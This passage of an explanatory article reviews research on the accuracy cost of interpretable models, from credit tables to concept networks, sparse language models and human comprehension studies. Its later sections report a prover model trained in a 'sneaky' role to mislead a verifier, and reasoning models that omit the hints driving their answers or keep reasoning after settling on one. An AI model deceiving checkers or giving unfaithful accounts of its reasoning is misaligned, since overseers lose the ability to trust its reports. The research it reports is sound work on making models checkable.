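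Their results also bear on Rudin's complaint about Breiman's grades, that old tree algorithms produce needlessly large trees. On the yes/no tasks, trees from an optimal search were much smaller than ordinary ones, as Rudin would expect. But they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. Better algorithms have made trees easier to read, but on this evidence they haven't closed the accuracy gap between single trees and forests.

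Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found a larger gap in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a study of explanation methods in which they also fitted ordinary models to eight yes/no datasets for reference. Four black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. The additive model, which can fit a curve to each input instead of a straight line, therefore closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. An explainable boosting machine can represent some interactions, which may be why it did so well in Krishnamoorthy's test.

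The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, so a firm that picked the best one for its data would probably see a larger gap. Only three of the eight datasets are about people (patients with suspected breast cancer, diabetes or heart disease). The others cover wine, spam, speech sounds and the breakdown of chemicals.

### Reading a neural network

Some researchers start from a neural network and try to make it readable. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a longer list in which only some entries are active for any given case. Each entry, or feature, is meant to stand for one thing. A rule-finding program then describes the cases that activate each feature most strongly, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

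On a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, the readable network had a macro F1 score of 0.700, compared with 0.701 for logistic regression, a standard linear model, and 0.716 for XGBoost. Macro F1 is high only if a model finds most of the cases in each class and is usually right when it assigns a case to one. To follow a single credit decision, a reader would have to look at 19 of the network's rules on average, with about three conditions each. For this lender, the network would take more work to understand than logistic regression and be no more accurate.

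The rules are also only approximate. In a dataset for predicting income, one feature's rule picks out unmarried people aged 37 or under with less than a certain level of education. It covers 61 per cent of the cases that strongly activate the feature, so the other 39 per cent activate it for reasons the rule leaves out. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but they concede that the rules are produced afterwards and that some features have no rule.

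XGBoost's advantage over the better of logistic regression and a decision tree was smaller on the three datasets about people than on the other four. It was 0.028 for income, 0.015 for bank customers who leave and 0.015 for credit, compared with 0.036 for spam, 0.042 for car ratings, 0.098 for forest types and 0.190 for recordings of gestures. Seven datasets are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits the argument that outcomes in people's lives are noisy and that noise favours simple models.

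### Choosing how many cases to inspect

Another kind of readable prediction averages the outcomes of similar past cases. If two of the five most similar past borrowers defaulted, the model predicts a 40 per cent risk, and a loan officer can look at all five files. Miftachov and colleagues build this into a tabular foundation model. They replace the last part of the network, which turns its internal description of a case into a prediction, with a weighted average of past outcomes. This method is called kernel regression, after the kernel, the formula that gives more similar cases more weight.

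The user can set how many cases count. On 55 datasets, the version that uses five equally weighted cases got 81.3 per cent of predictions right. When the researchers let the computer choose the number that worked best, accuracy rose to 82.8 per cent, but the prediction then drew on about 12 per cent of all past cases. A lender with 10,000 old files would have about 1,200 to read. The original opaque model, averaging over 32 runs, got 83.3 per cent. Using five cases instead lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, or 200 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 people. Giving all past cases equal weight gets about 70 per cent right, so the five-case version keeps most of the opaque model's gain over that baseline.

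Users can control the trade-off here, but how much intelligibility they lose depends on what they want to understand. They can see which past cases decided the outcome, but not why the model treats those cases as similar, because it measures similarity with 512 numbers from inside the network. In a test on 154 women screened for diabetes, predictions based on five neighbours chosen this way were right 75.3 per cent of the time, against 68.8 per cent for neighbours chosen by ordinary distance. The network's neighbours were closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, two of the main risk factors, but further away in insulin level and skin thickness. A doctor might find that reassuring, but it checks the similarity measure without explaining it. Miftachov and colleagues also didn't compare their method with an additive model, so we can't tell from their figures whether one would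 have done as well.

### What makes the gap large or small?

Interactions between inputs are the best-supported cause of a large gap, though they don't always favour the black box. One of Krishnamoorthy's artificial datasets has two important pairs among its 100 inputs, and each input in those pairs is of little use alone. Version A of the compact model reached an AUC of 0.960 and explainable boosting 0.956, while XGBoost reached 0.881. Boosted trees can represent such pairs, but because they are built one question at a time, they easily miss a question that helps only in combination with another.

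In another dataset, the outcome follows a rule on groups of three inputs, much like the odd-and-even rule for yes/no answers. All six models scored between 0.50 and 0.52, close to guessing. A pattern can be too complex for readable models and still give no advantage to the black boxes people use.

Data preparation also affects accuracy. When Krishnamoorthy's model evaluated each input separately and used only simple patterns, its average AUC over the 40 datasets was 0.821. Including inputs that help only in pairs raised the average to 0.897 without a black box. Someone who compared only the first version with XGBoost, which averaged 0.917, would have wrongly attributed most of the difference to interpretability.

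Small samples tend to narrow the gap, as the theory of estimation error predicts. On records of 155 hepatitis patients, 303 heart patients and 768 people tested for diabetes, the better version of Krishnamoorthy's model beat every other method by 0.005 to 0.010. The evidence from each dataset is weak, because a fifth of 155 patients is only 31 people to test on, and choosing the better of two versions after seeing the results inflates the model's lead.

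For now, a lender has to fit both interpretable and black-box models to its own records to find out how much their accuracy differs. Billa and colleagues used traits of a dataset, such as the number of cases and inputs, the balance between outcomes and the overlap between groups, to predict which interpretable model would perform best. This worked fairly well when the models predicted quantities but hardly at all for yes/no outcomes, which include most decisions about credit, bail and screening. They didn't test whether the same traits predict the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models.

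In Krishnamoorthy's tests, explainable boosting took 21 seconds to tune on average, and boosted trees took 8. The extra time is trivial even for a developer with a deadline, although checking the curves and repairing the data could still take people weeks.

### What the averages hide

The average AUC of 0.91 overstates how well these models predict people's behaviour, because much of it comes from easier tasks. Krishnamoorthy lists COMPAS recidivism, credit card default and responses to bank marketing among the hard real datasets, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.80. A single model's scores vary far more across datasets than different models' scores vary on the same dataset. For a court, how much the records can predict matters more than whether the model is a black box or a points table.

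An average over datasets can also hide a few large losses. If a readable model matches the black box on nine tasks and scores 0.10 lower on the tenth, the average gap is 0.01, which greatly understates the loss for someone who works on the tenth. The study behind the INSEAD article found roughly this pattern.

A model's average accuracy on a dataset doesn't show whose cases it gets wrong. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, published by the Wharton School, the marketing scholar Walter Zhang says simple rules sometimes discriminate more than complex models because they draw cruder distinctions between people. Two models with the same AUC can have very different patterns of error across groups, so a firm has to check each group separately, whichever model it chooses.

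### What is a gap of 0.01 worth?

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 1,000 of them would default. The bank can use a black box with an AUC of 0.78 or a points table with an AUC of 0.77. Assume that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width. If the bank sets its cutoff so that it refuses 20 per cent of the people who would have repaid, it also refuses about 599 of the 1,000 defaulters with the black box and 581 with the points table. The bank makes 18 more bad loans with the points table. If it loses $5,000 on each, the extra loss is $90,000, or $9 per applicant.

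The bank could instead tighten the cutoff until the points table also catches 599 defaulters, but it would then refuse about 120 more people who would have repaid. A gap of 0.001, like the one for explainable boosting, would mean about 2 extra bad loans or 12 extra refusals. A gap of 0.017, as in Selbæk and Hammer's data, would mean about 31 extra bad loans. The number of people affected grows with the number of applicants, so a gap too small for a credit union to notice could matter a lot to a national lender.

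These figures are only an illustration. The most careful published estimate of what a firm loses comes from retail. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) uses data from an experiment with 176,961 households, in which a durable goods retailer mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households in December 2003. Because the offers were assigned at random, Zhang could estimate how much profit any rule for choosing recipients would have made.

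Zhang's readable rule must state the whole policy for who gets a discount in one sentence. The best version with three conditions sends the discount to people who spend a lot at Christmas but not in spring, or who spent little during the previous holiday promotion. It earned 23 cents less per customer than the best black box, a loss of 7.5 per cent, but 38 cents more than sending the discount to everyone. That 38 cents is about 60 per cent of the black box's gain over sending it to everyone.

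Zhang puts the loss at $2.3 million a month for a firm with 10 million customers. He compares this with an expected penalty of $2 million, based on a 10 per cent chance of a $20 million fine under European data protection law, and notes that some firms may decide not to comply. The comparison is rough because the loss recurs every month while the fine is paid once, and because Zhang assumes that every month brings the same profits as a December promotion. A one-sentence limit is also much tighter than anything in Krishnamoorthy's comparison, and a retailer allowed to use a page of curves would probably lose less.

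The firm's loss from a less accurate model isn't the same as the public's. In the interview, Zhang says that accurate targeting can benefit customers when firms compete to offer them better deals, while a monopolist can use the same model to get more money out of each customer. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) reach a related conclusion in a theoretical model of a regulator who oversees a firm's algorithm but can absorb only limited information about it. They find that allowing only fully transparent models is inefficient as long as the bias from the firm's differing aims is small compared with the uncertainty that a better model could reduce. By that reasoning, the same gap of 0.01 could justify a black box at a lender whose interests are close to its borrowers', but be worth accepting for transparency at a lender whose interests are further from theirs.

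## Is the gap larger for images, text and large language models?

Present evidence suggests that the gap is larger for these models, though its size depends on how much of the model people want to understand. Image networks that show which parts of a picture led to their answer can be as accurate as ordinary ones, but networks that must base their answers on visible, named features can lose tens of percentage points of accuracy. Language models whose connections a researcher can trace need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability.

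### Why pixels and words are harder than columns

In a bank's records, the column for missed payments means the same thing for every applicant. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, is a list of 150,528 numbers (three per pixel), none of which has a fixed meaning. The 5,000th number may describe a beak in one photograph and the sky in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly all the numbers, even though the bird is the same.

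A generalised additive model of these photographs would have 150,528 curves. Anyone could read a curve showing how the amount of red at one point affects the prediction, but they would learn nothing about birds from it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) similarly point out in a survey of explainable AI that people can read linear models only if the inputs mean something, and that a single pixel doesn't. The additive model would also predict badly, because a beak is an arrangement of many pixels that can appear anywhere in the picture.

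A word's meaning depends on the words around it. "Bank" may refer to a lender or a riverside, and "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence. A neural network therefore builds its own features from the raw input, layer by layer. These features are hard to interpret because nobody chose or named them. Noise favours simple models for records about people, but it gives them little advantage with pictures.

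### Pointing to parts of a picture

A prototype network learns typical parts for each class, such as the head of a particular bird species, and classifies a new picture by how well its regions match them. The user sees the matching patches. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, compared their own prototype network and eight older ones with an ordinary image network. The table gives the percentage of pictures that some of these networks classified correctly:

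| Network | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet (2019) | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| PIP-Net (2023) | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| LucidPPN (2025) | 81.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 95.0 |
| OPAL (2026) | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

The eight older networks did worse than the ordinary one in 30 of 40 comparisons. OPAL did better than the ordinary network on all five datasets, by 1.56 percentage points on average.

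OPAL gives each class five slots, one per part. At every location in the picture, the slots of all the classes compete, so one location can't count strongly for two slots. Each slot then keeps only its best location, and the network chooses the class whose slots match best overall. When the researchers kept only the strongest locations but left out the fixed arrangement of slots, accuracy fell 9.86 points below the ordinary network's on average. The amount of accuracy lost by pointing to evidence therefore depended heavily on the design.

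The team also added OPAL to nine ordinary networks and tested each on the five datasets. The OPAL versions matched or beat the ordinary ones in 39 of 45 tests and never lost by more than 1 point. Some of the gains are suspiciously large. One network rose from 71.9 to 84.3 per cent on cars. A restriction can't improve on the best unrestricted model, so the ordinary version must have been far from its best. In the same tests, a large ordinary network got 82.1 per cent on cars while a smaller one of the same family got 87.8, which also suggests that the training didn't suit the ordinary networks.

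All five datasets involve telling similar things apart, and a single part can be enough to do so. OPAL also works only with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and its designers have not yet extended it to transformers. A year earlier, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) described building truly interpretable models that are as accurate as black boxes as an unresolved challenge.

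A patch also explains less than it seems to. It shows where the evidence is, but not whether the colour, shape or texture mattered. A box around the beak doesn't prove that the network relied on the beak, because a feature deep inside a standard network can depend on most or all of the picture (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*).

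### Naming what the picture shows

A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture on named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and then predicts the species from those scores. A user can check and correct each score. The standard test, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and researchers usually use 112 concepts. Popular versions of the model identify more than 70 per cent of the birds, so the loss of accuracy from making the model intelligible appears small.

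Saralajew and colleagues investigated where that accuracy comes from by giving simple classifiers the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier named the right species only 37.5 per cent of the time. A model that used only the concepts could do better than this, because annotators make mistakes and a photograph contains finer evidence than a yes/no label. But 37.5 per cent is so far below 70 per cent that the models were probably using something besides the concepts.

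Some of the extra information bypassed the scores. One popular variant, the concept embedding model, stores a list of numbers alongside each concept score. It identified 76.9 per cent of the birds, but a classifier that used only its scores identified 69.7 per cent. When the researchers trained it on separate labels for each photograph instead of one set per species, the figures were 67.5 and 52.2 per cent. A user who inspects the concept scores doesn't see the lists, which account for the difference.

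The scores also contained information unrelated to their names. In the usual training data, every photograph of a species has the same labels, even if it shows only the bird's head. A network can therefore get "red wing" right by recognising the species from its head. To limit this, the researchers restricted the network's features to patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The accuracy with which a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. It was 32 per cent with patches of 17 pixels and 16 per cent with patches of 9.

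Even the 33-pixel version mostly used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail. The concept embedding model hardly responded to the named parts. When the researchers blurred the part a concept referred to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19 per cent of cases.

Restricting the models to local evidence thus lowered accuracy by about 29 points on this benchmark. Not all of that loss comes from making the models intelligible, because small patches miss shapes and patterns, and changing the network may alter more than the patch size. A better list of concepts might also recover some of the loss. But much of the accuracy that made these models look competitive came from concepts that didn't match their names.

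In some models, the names mean nothing. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine designs in which each concept score is a weighted sum of image features and each class score is a weighted sum of concept scores. If f is the list of features, the calculation is

class scores = W₂(W₁f) = (W₂W₁)f

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. The two tables multiply into one, so the model can work as if the concept step weren't there. Tapli and colleagues show that such models still get more than 85 per cent of pictures right on a set of 100 classes when the "concepts" are random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. They fix this with a non-linear step that stops the tables from merging, after which accuracy does depend on the choice of concepts.

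*Clarity* (2026) similarly finds that concept models can stay accurate even when their concepts no longer match their stated meanings. The best counter-evidence is *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), whose method limits how much information passes from the picture into the concepts. It reports higher accuracy than a black box and less leakage. But it claims only that its models are about as interpretable as the original concept bottleneck models, and the bird audit found serious problems with a model of that type.

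### Language models with few connections

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost none of the weights are zero, so each unit affects many others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained at OpenAI on Python code with most of their weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was not zero.

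The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they switched off as many units as they could while the rest still did the task well. They called the remaining units and connections a circuit, and measured its size by counting the connections. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

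The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it. Each of the three circuits that the team studied closely took a researcher about a day to interpret.

One way to test this kind of understanding is to use it to predict mistakes. Another circuit detects whether a list contains further lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

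Gao and colleagues plotted prediction error against circuit size, giving a measured version of the frontier that DARPA only sketched in its chart. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger shifts the whole frontier, so a larger sparse model can be both more capable and easier to read than a smaller one.

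The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The frontier A(t) does not account for budgets, but a developer with only $1 million who wanted a sparse model would have to accept a much weaker one. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they acknowledge that some complex abilities may have no simple description.

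*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. This strengthens the case that sparsity helps people understand a model, but it doesn't reduce the computation sparse models need.

### Adding a layer of concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, seek a more limited form of intelligibility, and their model loses less accuracy. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The layer splits the model's score for each possible next token into contributions from these named concepts, from unnamed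 concepts learned during training, and from a remainder.

Suppose the score for "ballot" is 3.3, of which 2.0 comes from the concept "state elections", 0.9 from unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues' measure would put the contribution of concepts at 88 per cent of the score, which happens to be Steerling's average. But only 61 per cent comes from a named concept. The measure is a poor guide to how much a reader can understand, because it counts unnamed concepts the same as named ones.

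The team trained models with and without the layer to measure its effect on performance, using amounts of computing that varied about a thousandfold. They report a small loss that stays constant as scale increases. This is plausible, because the layer grows much more slowly than the rest of the model. It makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 per cent in Steerling.

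The size of the loss is less certain. In the fitted curves, models with the layer improve slightly faster than ordinary models as computing increases, so they would eventually overtake ordinary models if the trend continued. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, which the layer handicaps. The results are good evidence that the loss doesn't grow over the range they tested, but weaker evidence of how large it would be in a frontier model.

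Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary on the company's website, gives Steerling an average score of 51.6 on seven benchmarks. Six models of similar size score between 48.2 and 67.3, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling beats two of the three models that used about twice as much, and trails the third by 10 points. The models also differ in their training data, so the scores can't show how much of any gap comes from the concept layer.

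The layer shows which concepts raised a token's score, but the network below it, which determines which concepts are relevant, is still a black box. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

### When correct solutions are hard to check

People can sometimes do without an explanation of how a network works if they can check what it writes. If a model solves a maths problem in clear steps, for example, the reader can check the answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines how training a model only to give correct answers affects those steps.

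Researchers at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. As the model's training went on, people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

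The team's remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, become training material for the next verifier.

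Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and people got better at checking them. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at 20 percentage points, from 80 per cent accuracy for the model trained only for correctness to 60 per cent for the legible one.

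Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, keeping the same answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, so making the solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. Their version of the original game got only 22.3 per cent right, although they say it may have scored lower because the model couldn't reason before writing its proof. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

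### Is the written reasoning the real reason?

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution from an explanation of the model. A legible solution lets a reader check the answer, however the model reached it. Readers can do this with a maths problem, but a rejected loan applicant can't check a prediction that they would have defaulted. They need to know what led to the refusal, so it matters whether the model's written reasoning is faithful, that is, an accurate account of what influenced the answer.

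Many recent language models write out long reasoning before the answer the user sees. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting hints in the prompt. If a model answers B to a question but switches to C when told that an expert favours C, the hint has evidently influenced the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran tests of this kind on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models often failed to mention what had driven their answers, and that faithfulness was as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint. The paper also describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers examined the models' internal activity and found that some models had settled on an answer early but went on producing reasoning as if they were still working it out.

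*Lie to Me* (2026) found unfaithful reasoning in several families of models, but the degree varied widely. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. The hidden reasoning sometimes acknowledged a hint that the visible answer left out, so a person who receives only the answer may get a less faithful account than an auditor who can read the full record.

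The overall rate of faithful reasoning depended on the judging method. A Claude Sonnet model classed 69.7 per cent of the cases as faithful, while a method that combined keyword matching with another language model classed 82.6 per cent as faithful. The two methods differed by 43 points for hints that exploited the models' tendency to agree with the user. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as admitting an influence. If the reasoning mentions that an expert favours C and then argues for C on other grounds, one method might class it as faithful and another might not.

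These results don't show whether stronger models are more faithful. A difference of 13 points between judges could hide a real improvement from one generation to the next, or create the appearance of one. Stronger models may also follow fewer hints because they can answer correctly without them, which would leave only the hardest questions to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025 and are far less capable than today's best models, whose rates may differ. But greater accuracy alone is no reason to expect more faithful reasoning, since Kirchner and colleagues' model wrote worse explanations as its answers improved.

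Hint tests can also detect only the influences that researchers think to plant. A lender could change an applicant's postcode and rerun the model to see whether the loan decision changes, but it would first have to suspect that the postcode mattered. A model's explanations might mention every planted hint and still omit an influence that nobody tested.

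## Do people understand simple models better?

People understand simple models better only up to a point. People who see the formula of a very small model can predict its outputs better than people who don't. But experiments have found no general advantage for interpretable models over black boxes, and seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes.

The accuracy comparisons used the number of rules, leaves or curves as a stand-in for intelligibility. Those counts describe the model, but intelligibility also depends on the reader, so researchers have to test people.

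### Guessing what a model will predict

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. People were given a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and they saw either its formula or only its predictions.

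In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, which supports the idea that people understand simple models better. Those who saw the eight-input formula guessed worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. Everyone had already practised on ten apartments, so people without a formula could learn from those examples. A formula with eight inputs and one number for each is tiny by machine-learning standards, but it seems to have distracted people more than it helped them.

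Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, they followed the visible two-input formula no more closely than the hidden eight-input one, although copying the predictions would have made them more accurate.

The formula was also flawed because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, where the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the estimate. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.

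The likely cause is information overload. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula were no worse at correcting its errors than those who didn't. In the fourth, some people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model's error if they had no warning, but it made no significant difference if they had one.

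The participants were members of the public with no stake in the price, using one kind of model for one neighbourhood. The researchers themselves found the flaw by reading the formula, and they say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. Doctors could likewise see the asthma effect on the graph of the pneumonia model. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone who checks it carefully before it is used than to someone who consults it for one case after another.

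### Accuracy and understanding in one study

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both accuracy and understanding on two public policy problems. In the first, a school can give extra tutoring to a quarter of its students and wants to find those who will fail. The data cover 1,044 students in Portugal. In the second, a tax office can inspect a quarter of the houses in its area and wants to find those worth at least $645,000. The data cover 21,613 houses in King County, Washington.

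On both problems, the best black box got 89 per cent of cases right and the best interpretable model 88 per cent. The team also measured what share of the top-scoring quarter were correct, because the school and the tax office can act only on that quarter. For students, the best models of both kinds reached 77 per cent. For houses, the best black box reached 85 per cent and the best interpretable model 78 per cent, or 70 fewer correct houses in every 1,000 inspections. So whether there was a noticeable trade-off depended on the problem and the measure.

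To test understanding, the team recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. For each model, they saw a description and a ranking of its inputs by importance. For the interpretable model, they also saw its tree diagram or linear formula. For the black box, a random forest, some also saw a chart made with SHAP, a post hoc method that splits a prediction into a contribution from each input.

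Participants then had to predict the model's decision about one student or house, and name the input that mattered most to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was. On the two factual questions, the difference between black boxes and interpretable models was not statistically significant. These are some of the results for the school problem, where "confused" means an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for confusion:

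| What people saw | Model's accuracy | Named the most important input | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 87% | 20% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87% | 96% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 78% | 27% |
| Linear formula | 87% | 94% | 53% |

The linear formula was as accurate as the forest, and nearly everyone could name its main input, but more than half of its users were confused. The tree's users gave more wrong answers about the main input than users of any other model. In the housing version, 74 of the tree's 76 users chose one of three inputs, which got 30, 24 and 20 votes. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the input at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, although the ranking showed which one mattered most.

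According to the paper's statistics, people rated the interpretable models significantly more confusing on both problems and felt they understood them significantly less well on the housing problem. The paper's discussion contradicts these results by reporting no significant difference on any of its four measures of understanding.

But the black-box users had a lot of help. Someone who knows that the first-year grade matters most can guess that the model will flag a student with poor grades, without knowing how it combines that grade with other factors. Bell and colleagues compare this to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it makes a picture. Being able to make such guesses may be enough for a teacher who uses the model every day, but it doesn't make the model intelligible.

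The test was also fairly coarse. Each person answered one question of each type per model, and with about 160 answers in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. Some participants misread the question about the most important input and answered it for the individual student or house. Participants also didn't see XGBoost, the most accurate black box, which produced the 85 per cent on houses. The forest they saw only tied with the better of the two interpretable models on the top-quarter measure, for both problems.

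The study is good evidence that a diagram or formula doesn't automatically make a model intelligible to its users. It is weaker evidence that black boxes are just as intelligible, and it cites earlier work in which understanding fell as models became more complex.

### Learning by changing the inputs

People can also learn about a model by trying it out. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed 199 people an algorithm for admitting students to a master's programme. It was a linear formula with 15 inputs, fitted to 100 invented applicants. One group saw only a list of the inputs. The others could either browse 20 fixed examples or change an applicant's details and watch the decision change. Half of these displays also had a chart of how the inputs added up to the decision.

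Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions were about inputs whose names the researchers had hidden, so that people couldn't rely on knowing that universities favor high grades.

| Display | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| List of inputs | 4.6 |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 |
| Fixed examples and chart | 6.0 |
| Adjustable applicant | 6.9 |
| Adjustable applicant and chart | 7.5 |

Letting people change the inputs raised their scores by about two correct answers, and showing them the model's workings raised scores by about one. People spent nearly five minutes longer with the adjustable displays than with the fixed ones. An organisation could also offer an adjustable display for a black box, because the display needs only the model's outputs. A more complex model might be harder to learn this way, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one.

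Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong about a model that most researchers would call interpretable. People with a bachelor's degree scored about one point higher than people without one, but the displays helped both about equally.

### When people have to choose

Understanding a model takes time and may require giving up some accuracy, so it matters how much people want to understand it. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,475 people about this in seven studies. In representative samples from the United States and Britain, people rated how important it was to be able to understand an AI system's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5, averaged over many uses. They cared most when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce. In a separate study,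 the ratings stayed above 3.7 whether the system was 60 or 90 per cent accurate.

People's answers changed when they had to trade accuracy against explainability. In two of the studies, they moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high or resources scarce. Before, when there was no trade-off, those same conditions had made them value explanations more.

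The preference was modest, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers. The slider also included extremes that no lender or hospital faces, such as a system that is always wrong, which few people would want however well they understood it. We can't tell from these answers whether people would give up one percentage point of accuracy for an explanation, which is closer to the real choice for many records about people.

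Two British citizens' juries had more time to think. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, brought together 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry for five days each. The jurors heard expert witnesses and then chose between three systems:

- System A follows rules that people wrote. It is less accurate than a human expert but can explain its decisions fully.
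- System B is a random forest. It is as accurate as an expert, and people can find out which inputs matter but not how.
- System C uses deep learning. It is more accurate than an expert but offers no explanation.

The 36 jurors voted separately on four uses:

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
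| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons suggest that this pattern depends partly on what people can do with an explanation. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, whereas a rejected job applicant can use feedback to improve, and an offender may learn what to change. Jurors also thought the data on offenders and job applicants was more likely to be biased or subjective, and wanted people to be able to spot this. They doubted that a job has a single best candidate for the system to find. High stakes alone can't explain the pattern, because a wrong decision can be very serious in criminal justice as well as in medicine.

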